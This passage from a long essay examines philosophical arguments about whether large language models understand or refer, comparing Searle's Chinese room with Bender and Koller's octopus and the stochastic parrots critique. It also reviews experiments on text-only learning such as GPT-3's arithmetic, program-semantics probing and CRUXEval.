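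Like the ice cream diary, these examples show that a learner can sometimes infer what its data leave out, but they don't show that English text contains enough information for this. Piantadosi and Hill consider that an empirical question, and think nobody can answer it from a model's training data or design, because conceptual roles depend on how the model's internal states relate to one another.

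Piantadosi and Hill are less convincing about communicative intent. They present Bender and Koller as holding that meaning requires reference, but Bender and Koller defined meaning by what speakers want to bring about. Piantadosi and Hill do say that a model's words express an intended meaning if the words come from internal states with the right conceptual roles, but that isn't yet the intent of someone who says "Open the window!" to get a window opened. To account for that kind of intent, they suggest that large models probably do some implicit planning, which was mostly a conjecture in 2022.

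The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport holds that syntax can be enough for the kind of semantics that understanding requires. Searle's main premise is that syntax is not enough for semantics, but the two disagree partly over what "syntax" means. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025), Rapaport counts as syntax every relation among a system's own words and symbols, including conceptual roles. Searle's premise seems obvious if syntax means matching symbols by shape, but much less so if it includes everything that connects "stamp" with "letter" and "payment", since conceptual role theorists think such connections make up most of a word's meaning.

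Rapaport also replies to the description of language models as stochastic parrots. He points out that a human brain "at bottom" fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this yields meaning. So a low-level description of a mechanism doesn't rule out meaning, although it gives no reason to think that any particular mechanism has it. Rapaport himself says it is not at all clear that language models understand.

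The main difficulty for conceptual role theory is that a network of concepts can be perfectly coherent without being about anything real. A long fantasy novel, for example, may describe an invented postal service in consistent detail. *The Vector Grounding Problem* asks what makes one coherent network, out of indefinitely many, the right one for our world, and how anyone came to have it. The paper makes a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also concludes that even theories based on inference need some contact with the world, as when somebody points and says "this is a cat".

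Defenders of language models can explain how a model came to have a suitable network of relations among words by pointing out that it learned from texts written by people who buy and use real stamps. This is a good answer, but it depends on where the words came from as well as how they relate to one another.

### Names at second hand

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that the history of a word's use can settle what it refers to, even when the speaker knows very little about it. Philosophers call this view externalism. On this view, people today can refer to Aristotle because his name reached them through a chain of speakers and writers that goes back to people who knew him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen of New York University apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023).

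In Mandelkern and Linzen's main example, a student called Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads a one-sentence article that says Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts the news to a friend. Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. His message is still a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same words, they wouldn't have said anything about anybody. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's message is different because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

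Now suppose a language model learns from the same article and prints the same false sentence. Its word "Peano" has the same history as Luke's. Bender and Koller say that the training data contain only form, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms have histories that connect them to things in the world, whether or not the model has access to those histories.

Putnam's Twin Earth example shows why history might matter more than conceptual role. He imagined a planet whose lakes and rivers contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have written the same things about "water", so a model trained on either planet's texts would have learned the same role for the word. But Putnam held that even then the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

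Luke can refer in this way while being wrong about nearly everything, so this kind of reference is much less than understanding. Bender and Koller asked whether a model could learn how words connect with meanings, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words are connected to their referents, so both could be right. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a chatbot's mistake about Peano is a false statement about a real person, and somebody checking it would treat it that way anyway.

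Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they offer another thought experiment to make this plausible. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and lets him reply. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined the community and that his words refer. But because Izzy is human, we naturally assume that he wants to get out, which is harder to assume about a model.

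The philosopher Gary Ostertag thinks Mandelkern and Linzen need more than a word's history to explain what it refers to. In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), he points out that in Kripke's account, people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag also asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Its history explains why it doesn't refer to XYZ, because there was no XYZ on Earth when people began to use the word. But every sample of water anyone ever named contained oxygen, so any causal chain that leads back to H₂O leads back to oxygen too. Ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, but chemists also use the word in more than one way. A chemist who wants warm water for heating a flask isn't asking for the same thing as one running an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

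Ostertag's puzzle shows that something besides a word's history must settle what "water" refers to. But the puzzle applies as much to people's words as to a model's, and once people have settled what a word refers to, it isn't obvious that each new user must settle it again. The need for an intention is the more serious problem. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need at least an implicit intention to follow their community's usage, but leave open whether models can have one. They warn against asking more of models than of young children, who can refer to things without being able to explain what a community of speakers is.

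Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that models can't have the intentions that meaning requires. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false, because what she meant by "bat" matters more than the most sensible interpretation. They add that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a word needs intentions behind it to have a literal meaning, and they conclude that if a model has no such intentions, its output has no literal meaning.

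Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but context may still settle what a word means when there is no such intention. If a chatbot writes three paragraphs about how to oil a cricket bat, it would be odd to insist that "bat" is no more about sports equipment than about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output, even though they consider that output meaningless.

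### Rewarded for being right

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for meaning in a model's internal states. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, final version February 2026), they argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection, and if a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information.

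Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire because fire causes it, but unlike a representation, it can't be wrong. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a representation can be wrong because its history has given it a function. For example, some neurons in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they did. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

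Coelho Mollo and Millière think text gives language models the causal connection to the world. The connection is indirect because it passes through the people who wrote the text, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have never been near it.

The selection is harder to find, because learning to predict the next word seems to give a model's states a function only within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers partly for truth. Suppose a model sometimes says Australia's capital is Sydney and sometimes Canberra. Raters prefer Canberra, and training strengthens the internal states that led to that answer. Those states survive because they carry information about Australia, so they acquire the function of tracking a fact about it. If they later contribute to a wrong answer,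 the model has misrepresented Australia as well as given an answer that raters would score poorly.

A state can have this function and perform it badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of prey animals that often flee when there is no predator, because fleeing needlessly harms them much less than failing to notice a real predator. Their theory therefore explains what a model's answer is about, but not how likely it is to be right.

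*The Vector Grounding Problem* also argues that connecting a model to cameras or a robot isn't enough to ground its words, though many people expect it to be. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, isn't grounded, because nothing in its training gave its internal states the function of representing the world correctly. SayCan used a language model to break requests to a robot, such as "bring me an apple", into steps. But nobody adjusted the language model according to whether the apple arrived, so connecting it to a robot didn't ground its words. In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics are more interesting, because their training does connect perception and action with success.

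The best objection is that a model's connection with the world depends on human raters. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Florin Cojocariu of the University of Bucharest compares a chatbot with a frog. Frogs that snapped at shadows went hungry, so over many generations flies shaped the frog's fly detector. People shape a chatbot by approving or rejecting its sentences, so Cojocariu says it borrows its connection with the world from them. If most raters believed the Great Wall of China was visible from the moon, they would reward a model for saying so, and its states would come to track the raters' mistake.

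That is a strong objection to relying on ratings, but a weaker one to training in which a program checks the answers. Such training has become common since Coelho Mollo and Millière first made their argument. When a computer runs a model's code against tests, the code passes or fails regardless of what anyone believes about it. But these checks mostly cover subjects like mathematics and programming, so they do little to connect a model with frogs or flies.

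Another objection is that the theory finds representations in too many places. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from the controller on an industrial machine, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide it to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device represents something, because they say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with most of what Searle believed about computers, though not with his view that a machine's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

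### Taking the behaviour at face value

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the far bolder claim that ChatGPT can know, believe and want things. They call it "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", as quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). They leave consciousness out of the argument.

Cappelen and Dever start from what any user can observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions. They think philosophers go wrong by starting instead from the details of the mechanism or from a theory of the mind. To these observations they add connections that people ordinarily accept when they talk about one another: somebody who answers a question normally knows the answer, somebody who knows a thing also believes it, and somebody who makes a suggestion intends to do so. They see no good reason to drop these connections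 for chatbots. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued similarly in a *Nature* comment that what current models can do is evidence of human-level general intelligence.

This approach is attractive partly because it doesn't make meaning depend on a single factor, such as a body or the right causal chain. A model's mistakes don't refute it, since people who reason badly still have beliefs.

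The weak point of Cappelen and Dever's argument is its first step, "ChatGPT answered my question". The argument needs this to be true in the same sense as it would be of a person, which sceptics deny. A ticket machine "tells" a passenger the fare, but nobody infers that it knows the fare or wants to help. ChatGPT's behaviour is much richer than a ticket machine's, and that is some evidence for their view, as it would be with an animal. But more right answers will not persuade anyone who was convinced by Searle's Chinese room.

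In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts. Bender answered this argument in a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, and said that Chen and colleagues were still making it that year. She objects that Agüera y Arcas can't show that language models have inner lives and relationships like people's. She also says that comparing Deafblind people to language models dehumanises them, because it likens them to something patently not human.

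Her second point is a moral objection to the comparison, and it doesn't refute the narrow claim about the senses. But Keller's example gives only weak support to the case for language models, because she had touch, taste and smell, and a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Keller's life shows that a person can learn language without sight or hearing, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn it from text alone.

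Bender also replied more directly to people who judge a model by its text, saying that "the meaning is not in the text". In one of her examples, somebody wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. The friend says yes, but when the first person concludes that the friend recommends an umbrella, the friend replies, "I didn't say that." The friend has publicly committed to the claim that it is raining, but the two of them have to work out together whether the answer was also advice. Bender describes communication as a joint activity of this kind.

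This is a good description of conversation, and it explains why a transcript can't show everything the speakers did. But it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can take part. A chatbot can also deny having given advice about the umbrella, then retract the denial when the user points to an earlier message. Bender would say that only the user is making sense of these replies, but the umbrella example can't establish that because it assumes two human speakers.

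### Libraries that write

People who reject Cappelen and Dever's conclusion need another explanation of why chatbots behave so much like agents. Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans offered one in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argued that such models are not best seen as intelligent agents, and compared them with writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered. In their view, asking whether a model understands its text makes no more sense than asking whether a library understands its books. They would rather ask how the technology changes what people learn from one another and who benefits from it.

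In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald worked out what this view implies about meaning. They imagine that a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though derivatively, because an author used the name to refer to him. Nobody intended to make the copy, so this kind of reference doesn't depend on the intention that Ostertag and Kripke require.

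But language models mostly write new sentences, and it is less clear how a new sentence could inherit its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One copies words at random from human texts. Each word still refers to something, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is a fluke, like one formed by wind blowing sand. Another program takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces the name with one copied from a different human text. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. If the original sentence had a different structure, the output would too. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models pass on high-level features of human text in a similar way, so even the models' new sentences can have derivative meaning.

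Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. Models can invent a name for a new thing and go on using it. Suppose a chatbot helps someone plan a novel, makes up a village called Ostrelby, and uses the name correctly for the rest of the conversation. No earlier text used the word for that village, so the chatbot can't have copied its reference from anyone else. They think such behaviour is easier to explain if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Some philosophers hold that a system has these states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that anyone with some confidence in that theory should take invented names as evidence that language models have these states.

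Naming new things is weaker evidence of meaning than it looks, since much simpler machines do it. A digital camera labels a photograph IMG_0042 and later retrieves the right picture by that name, and we can explain this without mentioning the camera's beliefs. A chatbot uses "Ostrelby" more flexibly, so the difference between the two must lie in that flexibility rather than in the use of a new name.

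New discoveries are a bigger problem for the comparison with libraries. Gopnik's cultural technologies pass on what people already know, but systems built on language models have produced new mathematics that no library could have contained. "Passing on human information" is therefore no longer a full description of what these systems do. This doesn't prove that they are agents, because a pocket calculator also gives answers that nobody has written down.

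The comparison with a library is still useful for the many questions that people have already answered somewhere. A reader can judge a library book by its author, publisher and date, but a language model blends what thousands of people wrote, including people who were joking or wrong. Unless the chatbot has looked something up and links to the page, its user can't tell whose information they are getting.

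## Which premises changed between 1980 and 2020

Many writers treat the octopus and the stochastic parrot as updated versions of the Chinese room. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that Bender and Koller apply Harnad's version of Searle's argument to language models. *Large Language Models* (2023) objects that critics who deny that models "really" understand often rely on the Chinese room and seldom explain what real understanding would be. *A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Searle and the parrot paper and answers them together.

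Bender and Koller do cite Searle. In their retelling, a person who doesn't speak Chinese answers questions by consulting "a library of Chinese books", and no understanding happens anywhere inside the system. Bender and colleagues don't cite him, and rely on Bender and Koller for their claim about meaning. In most other respects the three arguments differ:

| | Chinese room (1980) | Octopus (2020) | Stochastic parrots (2021) |
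|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any computer, considered only as something that runs a program | Any system trained only to predict text | Large language models, especially those that generate text |
| What is missing | Causal powers equal to a brain's | A link from words to the world and to speakers' intents | The same link, and anyone accountable for the words |
| Behaviour | Perfect, by stipulation | Good at small talk, but bound to fail a sensitive enough test | High test scores, partly from shortcuts, and fluent text that may be false |
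| Scope | Every program, for ever | One kind of training, with any amount of text | Language models of that kind, as people use them |
| Remedy | A machine with the right causal powers, whatever its program | Perception, interaction or other evidence of intent | Other methods that do capture meaning, and caution about imitating people |
| Kind of claim | An impossibility in principle, with no prediction about behaviour | An impossibility in principle, with a prediction about behaviour | A description of a technology and a warning about its use |

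### What convincing output proves

All three texts deny that convincing output proves understanding, and they explain in similar ways why people think it does. Searle wrote that any intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. Bender and Koller write that the octopus's words don't make sense, but the islander who accepts "Cool idea, great job!" can make sense of them. Bender and colleagues write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

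The islander interprets the octopus's reply generously, since its stock phrase would suit almost any message. Searle's outsiders don't have to make up for any fault in the answers they receive. His example is therefore about whether good answers show understanding, while this part of the octopus story is about how a poor answer can pass for a good one.

The complaint in *Large Language Models* that "real" understanding goes unexplained applies better to Searle than to Bender and Koller. Searle thought he needed only clear cases where the word applies, such as his understanding of English, and where it doesn't, such as his adding machine. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent, but this definition fits awkwardly with their verdict on the room. If understanding a question means working out what the person asking wants, a room that always gives a suitable answer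 seems to contain something that has worked it out. They could reply that the people who wrote the rulebook did so in advance.

### Who wrote the rulebook

Schank's programmers knew about restaurants from eating in them, and they wrote that knowledge into the scripts. Searle's imaginary programmers keep improving their rules until the Chinese answers are perfect. He doesn't need to explain how they do it, because he is asking what happens when somebody follows the rules. Bender and Koller point out that the training process for a language model also has access only to form. They ask whether anyone could write the rulebook by studying Chinese text alone.

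Another of Bender's thought experiments shows the change clearly. As *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) retells it, a person who knows neither Thai nor its alphabet is locked in a library full of Thai books, and could never work out what the words mean without something in the real world to connect them to. The paper says this recalls the Chinese room, and the settings are alike. But the person in the library has to learn everything, because they lack the rules that spare the man in Searle's room from having to learn anything.

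*Machines of Meaning* (2024) finds two topics in Searle's argument. One is whether symbols mean anything to the machine itself, through its own experience, and the other is the difference between a program and the hardware that runs it. Bender and Koller took up only the question about experience. Their octopus is an animal that has a brain and gets lonely. By Searle's standards he has the right causal powers, yet they say he can't learn what "coconut" means. Replacing his brain with a computer would make no difference to their argument.

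This also explains why the two arguments differ so much in scope. Searle said that his argument applied equally to ELIZA, to Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU and to any other computer simulation of the mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* stresses that he framed it so that new technology would make no difference. A system trained in a new way is still a program, so Searle's argument still covers it. Bender and Koller's argument stops applying once the training data include enough besides form.

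The LessWrong post *A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots* doesn't allow for this difference. It suggests that one layer of a language model might fairly count as a stochastic parrot, but argues that a stack of 30 to 100 layers needn't be one, just as a brain can understand Chinese although no neuron does. This is the systems reply again, and it's a reasonable answer to anyone who infers a lack of understanding from the simplicity of the parts. But Bender and Koller object to the training data and allow any kind of language model, so the number of layers doesn't affect their argument. The post also suggests that a model learns to handle meaning by predicting text from people who could handle it themselves, which is a better reply because it disputes the claim about the data.

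### Granted or predicted

Rapaport sets out three claims that can't all be true:

1. Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current language models pass it.
3. Current language models are stochastic parrots that don't think.

Searle's supporters deny that passing the test shows understanding, because the room passes and, they say, nothing in it understands Chinese. Bender and Koller don't need this premise, and they explicitly set aside whether passing would show intelligence. They instead reject the claim that a text-only model could pass, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

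Searle could grant that the answers were perfect because he thought understanding would still be missing. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), which defends his argument, describes the man in the room getting the same joke in Chinese and in English. He can hand out the Chinese symbols for "very funny", but only the English version could make him laugh. Nobody outside would see any difference between the two written replies.

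Bender and Koller predict that the octopus's lack of understanding will eventually show in how it uses language, whereas Searle makes no such prediction about the Chinese room. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes their argument to be that harder questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding was. That is a fair reading, since Bender and Koller say that the octopus's use of language will "eventually diverge" from that of somebody whose words are connected to the world, though they don't say how long this will take.

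Experiments therefore matter to Bender and Koller's argument but not to Searle's. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) observes that measures of accuracy and of hallucination (false or unverifiable output) don't address whether a machine genuinely thinks. That is correct about Searle's question, since he assumed perfect accuracy from the start. But accuracy does matter to Bender and Koller's prediction, which becomes a little less credible each time a text-only model passes a hard test.

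Bender and colleagues are less definite in the 2021 paper. They say that models "cheat" their way through tests of understanding, so they too seem to expect better tests to reveal that the models don't understand. But their warning about readers who trust fluent text doesn't depend on that expectation.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats the parrot argument as a separate challenge, which asks whether learning to predict the next word can give a model internal states that represent anything. It concludes that researchers need to study the models carefully to answer this, whereas such study would not settle the Chinese room argument. It also objects that the parrot argument would rule out representation in other systems trained to recognise patterns, such as computer vision models, which people often accept do represent features of the world. This objection works against the view that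 learning patterns is the problem. It doesn't work against Bender and Koller, who think the problem is training on text alone, because a vision model learns from pictures.

### The cure that Searle rejected

Bender and Koller accept the remedy of adding photographs or records of interaction to the text, which they call "an exciting avenue of research". They also think large language models may turn out to be important components of a machine that understands language as people do.

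Searle had already heard a similar proposal at Yale, where people called it the robot reply. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it, the reply is that manipulating symbols "needs to be grounded in the outside world" through causal relations with the things the symbols stand for. Bender and Koller might have put it the same way. Searle answered that perceptual and motor abilities add "nothing by way of understanding" to the original program. By his reasoning, a recording of where a listener looked would only give the man in the room more symbols he doesn't understand.

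Searle accepted that a program might be part of how people understand, but said nobody had given "the slightest reason" to believe it. Some people at Berkeley suggested that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes understanding requires. He had no real objection, but said this redefined AI as whatever produces cognition artificially, and so gave up the claim about programs that he had set out to refute.

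Searle's argument and Bender and Koller's argument are incompatible as they stand. If Searle was right that a robot's camera adds no understanding, then Bender and Koller are wrong that adding photographs could give a program understanding. They cite Searle with approval but don't mention that he rejected this kind of remedy.

One way to reconcile Searle with Bender and Koller is to use "understanding" in two senses. A robot might recover what speakers want, which is Bender and Koller's sense, and still have no mental states that are about anything, which is Searle's. But then Searle's verdict on the room no longer supports Bender and Koller's verdict on language models, because the verdicts are about different kinds of understanding.

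The other way is to drop Searle's answer to the robot reply, which seems the better choice because that answer depends on his own view of meaning. Harnad did this when he proposed grounding symbols in the senses. Bender and Koller took the problem from Harnad, so their version of Searle's argument also lacks that answer.

### Four machines

Searle reaches the same verdict on every computer program, so applying both arguments to particular machines mainly shows which of them Bender and Koller's argument covers.

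Searle had in mind Schank's program SAM, which answered questions about restaurant stories. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to SAM, because nobody trained it to predict text, but SAM may still not have understood anything in their sense. They also say that meaning can't simply be a relation between form and "deep syntax", such as a diagram of how the parts of a sentence depend on one another. SAM turned sentences into Schank's notation, where ATRANS stands for a transfer of possession. If nothing connects ATRANS with actual menus and tips, the notation looks like deep syntax too. A defender of SAM could reply that its stories concern an imaginary restaurant, and that Bender and Koller allow intents to be about imaginary worlds. Their octopus thought experiment doesn't settle this, because the octopus had to learn from messages, while SAM got its knowledge from people.

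The two arguments reach the most similar conclusions about GPT-2, which learned only from text and gave the islander useless advice about the bear. But the conclusions still differ. Searle insists that a computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his understanding of German. Bender and Koller think that such models learn a reflection of meaning that is very useful in applications. They also treat the bad advice as an illustration of their point, whereas Searle would have judged GPT-2 the same way even if its advice had saved her life.

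If a model trained only on plain text could answer every written question, including the islander's, as well as the best-informed person, Searle would recognise it as his room, with a rulebook that came from training. Bender and Koller predict that nobody will ever build such a model. If somebody did, Searle's argument would be as strong as before, but Bender and Koller would have to withdraw their prediction or explain why it had never mattered.

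A 2026 chatbot has learned from text, captioned pictures and people's ratings of its answers. This would not change Searle's mind, because pictures reach the program as numbers and ratings only change which rules it follows. He considered even a perfectly lifelike robot run by a program "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

Bender and Koller's argument no longer settles whether a chatbot understands language. Training data now include captioned pictures as well as plain text, and ratings that record whether an answer gave people what they wanted. Those ratings resemble the dialogues labelled for success that Bender and Koller accept as evidence of intent. It doesn't follow that the chatbot understands. They say a system could learn meaning only to the extent that its data represent intent, and a thumbs-up carries much less information about intent than a conversation between a parent and a toddler.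 But their argument is about what is impossible in principle, so it can't be used to determine how much information is enough.

People often overlook this limit. Guerzhoy, for example, takes the octopus to stand for GPT-4 and Claude 3 as well as GPT-2, although developers had trained both later models with human feedback. Bender and colleagues distinguish between steering a model and giving it communicative intent. This distinction is a more convincing argument against the chatbot when the training shapes its style than when ratings reward it for doing what the user asked.

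Bender could defend her view that today's chatbots manipulate only form by arguing that captions and ratings contain too little information about what speakers intend. That would be consistent with the 2020 paper but would need evidence. Or she could argue that pictures and ratings are just more numbers by the time they reach the model. Searle answered the robot reply in the same way, but this argument would rule out the remedy that Bender and Koller proposed.

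### Falling back on Searle

Whenever a model succeeds at a task that seemed to require understanding, it is tempting to conclude that the task didn't require it. Bender and Koller faced this temptation with translation systems that learn each language separately. They concede that accurate translation by such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that it may not require understanding.

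That may be true of translation, but somebody could say the same about arithmetic, advice on bears and anything else a text-only model learns to do. Each time, the list of tasks that require understanding would get shorter. If the list were ever empty, no behaviour would count as evidence of understanding, which is Searle's position.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reads Bender and Koller as saying that systems which deal only with form by definition don't understand language. It also turns their octopus story into a test, which a system passes if an average questioner in an unrestricted conversation would think it understands. This helps to show that Bender and Koller must choose between ruling out understanding by definition and judging it by behaviour. If the octopus's failure with the bear counts against him, then success ought to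 count in his favour. Searle avoids the problem because he never treated behaviour as evidence either way.

A person can honestly move from Bender and Koller's argument to Searle's, deciding that text contains more about meaning than Bender and Koller thought while still believing that no program understands anything. But they then face different objections. Searle's argument requires a view on whether a system can understand something that its operator doesn't, a question Bender and Koller never had to settle, so anyone who adopts it has to deal with the systems and virtual mind replies.

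Bender and Koller wanted researchers to look beyond plain text, and they gave reasons why gaze recordings or photographs might help. Those reasons no longer apply if no program can understand, whatever its training data. Searle's argument also gives no reason to expect the next model to make mistakes, since it is compatible with a machine that makes none.

Relying on Searle's argument may also bring in consciousness, which Bender and Koller's definition doesn't mention. By 2010 Searle described his conclusion as being about consciousness and intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change, and that people who don't link understanding to consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

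Bender and Koller could narrow their claim without relying on Searle. They could give up the prediction about written conversation and keep the one about photographs, that a model trained on text alone can't point to the cute dog in Kim's picture. This is still a claim about behaviour, and it is very likely true of a model that has never received an image. But it gives no reason to expect the model's written answers about dogs to be wrong.

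## Tests of the predictions about text-only learning

Bender and Koller expected a model that had learned only from text to be unable to give useful advice about a bear attack, execute a Java program, or find the cute dog in Kim's photograph. They also named accurate translation by a system that had learned each language separately as a success that would seem to contradict them. Researchers have since tried versions of all four tasks.

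A fair test needs a model that has learned only from text, which rules out the best-known ones. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings when it launched in 2022, and developers have since added training on captioned pictures and the results of running code. If such a chatbot gives good advice about bears, the extra training may be the reason, so its success doesn't refute a claim about text alone. The original GPT-3 of 2020 is a much better test case because it learned only to predict text.

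### The sum and the bear

Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could reliably finish "Three plus five equals", and GPT-2 couldn't. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before Bender and Koller presented their paper. With some worked examples in its input, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't simply have memorised the answers. In some of its wrong answers it had failed to carry a one, a mistake people make when they work out a sum.

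GPT-3's addition scores fell to about 25% with four digits and 9% with five, so it had learned something narrower than the general rule for addition. Part of the trouble was that software cuts long numbers into tokens, often in awkward places, before the model receives them. Gwern Branwen, a blogger who spent much of 2020 experimenting with the model, reports in *GPT 3* that its arithmetic improved enormously when people wrote the numbers with commas. Commas add no information about quantities, so at least some of the failures were not caused by a missing connection to the world.

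The result for the bear is less clear. Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3 and, with what *To Dissect an Octopus* calls "some cajoling", got reasonable-sounding advice. Michael thought GPT-3 was roughly recalling the National Park Service's advice on bears, and that a model that needs such careful prompting is hardly a helpful partner in conversation.

Branwen's general answer to such complaints is that a good reply proves a model has some piece of knowledge, while a bad one may only be the result of a poor prompt. For example, on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's trials but over 70% with better prompts. That is a sound reason not to read much into GPT-2's failure with the bear. But a person who rewrites a prompt until the reply is sensible is helping to produce the answer. Branwen also reckoned that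 he had to read three to five of GPT-3's poems to find one worth showing, and someone running from a bear would not have time to choose among several replies.

Bender and Koller also never specified what a correct reply would be. The usual advice in North America is to fight back against a black bear but to play dead if a grizzly attacks in self-defense, and they didn't name the species in their prompt.

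Chatbots now readily give standard safety advice. In MakeUseOf's *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness*, ChatGPT advises a person hunted by wolves to stay calm, not run, look big and keep eye contact, and the article describes its advice on bears as similar. Even without the confound, these answers wouldn't test what the example was meant to test. The islander needed someone to invent a weapon from two sticks in a situation new to both of them, whereas ChatGPT could repeat advice that is common on the web.

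Tests with invented material are better suited to the question. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks that resemble made-up languages, so a model has much less to recall, and presents the results as evidence that models abstract by way of meaning. Because it includes GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on images and ratings as well as text, the study bears more directly on the parrot description than on Bender and Koller's narrower claim. It also includes OLMo, whose developers publish its training data so that other researchers can inspect it.

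### What programs do

In the Java example, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to give a program's output. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT report a smaller, more controlled experiment in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They generated random programs in a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. The robot can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers.

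In the training text, each program followed several examples of what it should achieve, each showing the grid before and after the program ran. In a simple case, the robot might start on the first square facing right and end on the third, and the program would be "move, move". An ordinary language model learned to predict this text one token at a time. Nobody told it what "move" did, and the text never showed the robot partway through a program.

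Jin and Rinard then gave the trained model new pairs of grids, and about 92% of the time it wrote a program that turned the first grid into the second. In an early version of the experiment, its correct programs were shorter on average than the ones it had learned from, so it wasn't just producing typical training examples. (They also looked for the robot's unseen intermediate positions in the model's internal states, and found them.)

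Bender and Koller's Java example left out the kind of information that the before-and-after grids provide, so this experiment doesn't show that a model can learn what programs do from code alone. It does count against their claim that a learner could get the meaning of Java from unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Jin and Rinard didn't equip their model to do this, and it learned to use the examples anyway, because they helped it predict the next token. However, every program in the training text had its examples in the same place and format, whereas on GitHub a learner would have to find the tests among millions of files.

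Predicting a program's output has become a routine test, though Bender and Koller thought it a ridiculous thing to ask of such a model. CRUXEval, released in January 2024, consists of 800 short Python functions. A typical question might give a function that reverses a word and drops the first letter of the result, and ask what it returns for "stamp" (the answer is "mats"). Meta's Code Llama, with 34 billion parameters, got 46% of the outputs right. GPT-4 got 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

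Code Llama's lower score is the more informative of the two, because Meta trained this version to predict text and code, without pictures or human ratings, and it could not run code. It got nearly half the answers right, which is far too many for luck, since an answer could be any string, number or list. But the training text included ordinary web pages as well as code, and programming tutorials often print a program's output underneath it. Later scores are less useful for this purpose because developers now reward models for code that runs correctly.

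Bender and Koller's strict prediction, about code that contains no inputs or outputs, is therefore still untested, though it may well be true. Programmers routinely write down what their programs should return, so a collection without such clues would be very different from the code on GitHub.

### Photographs that nobody captioned

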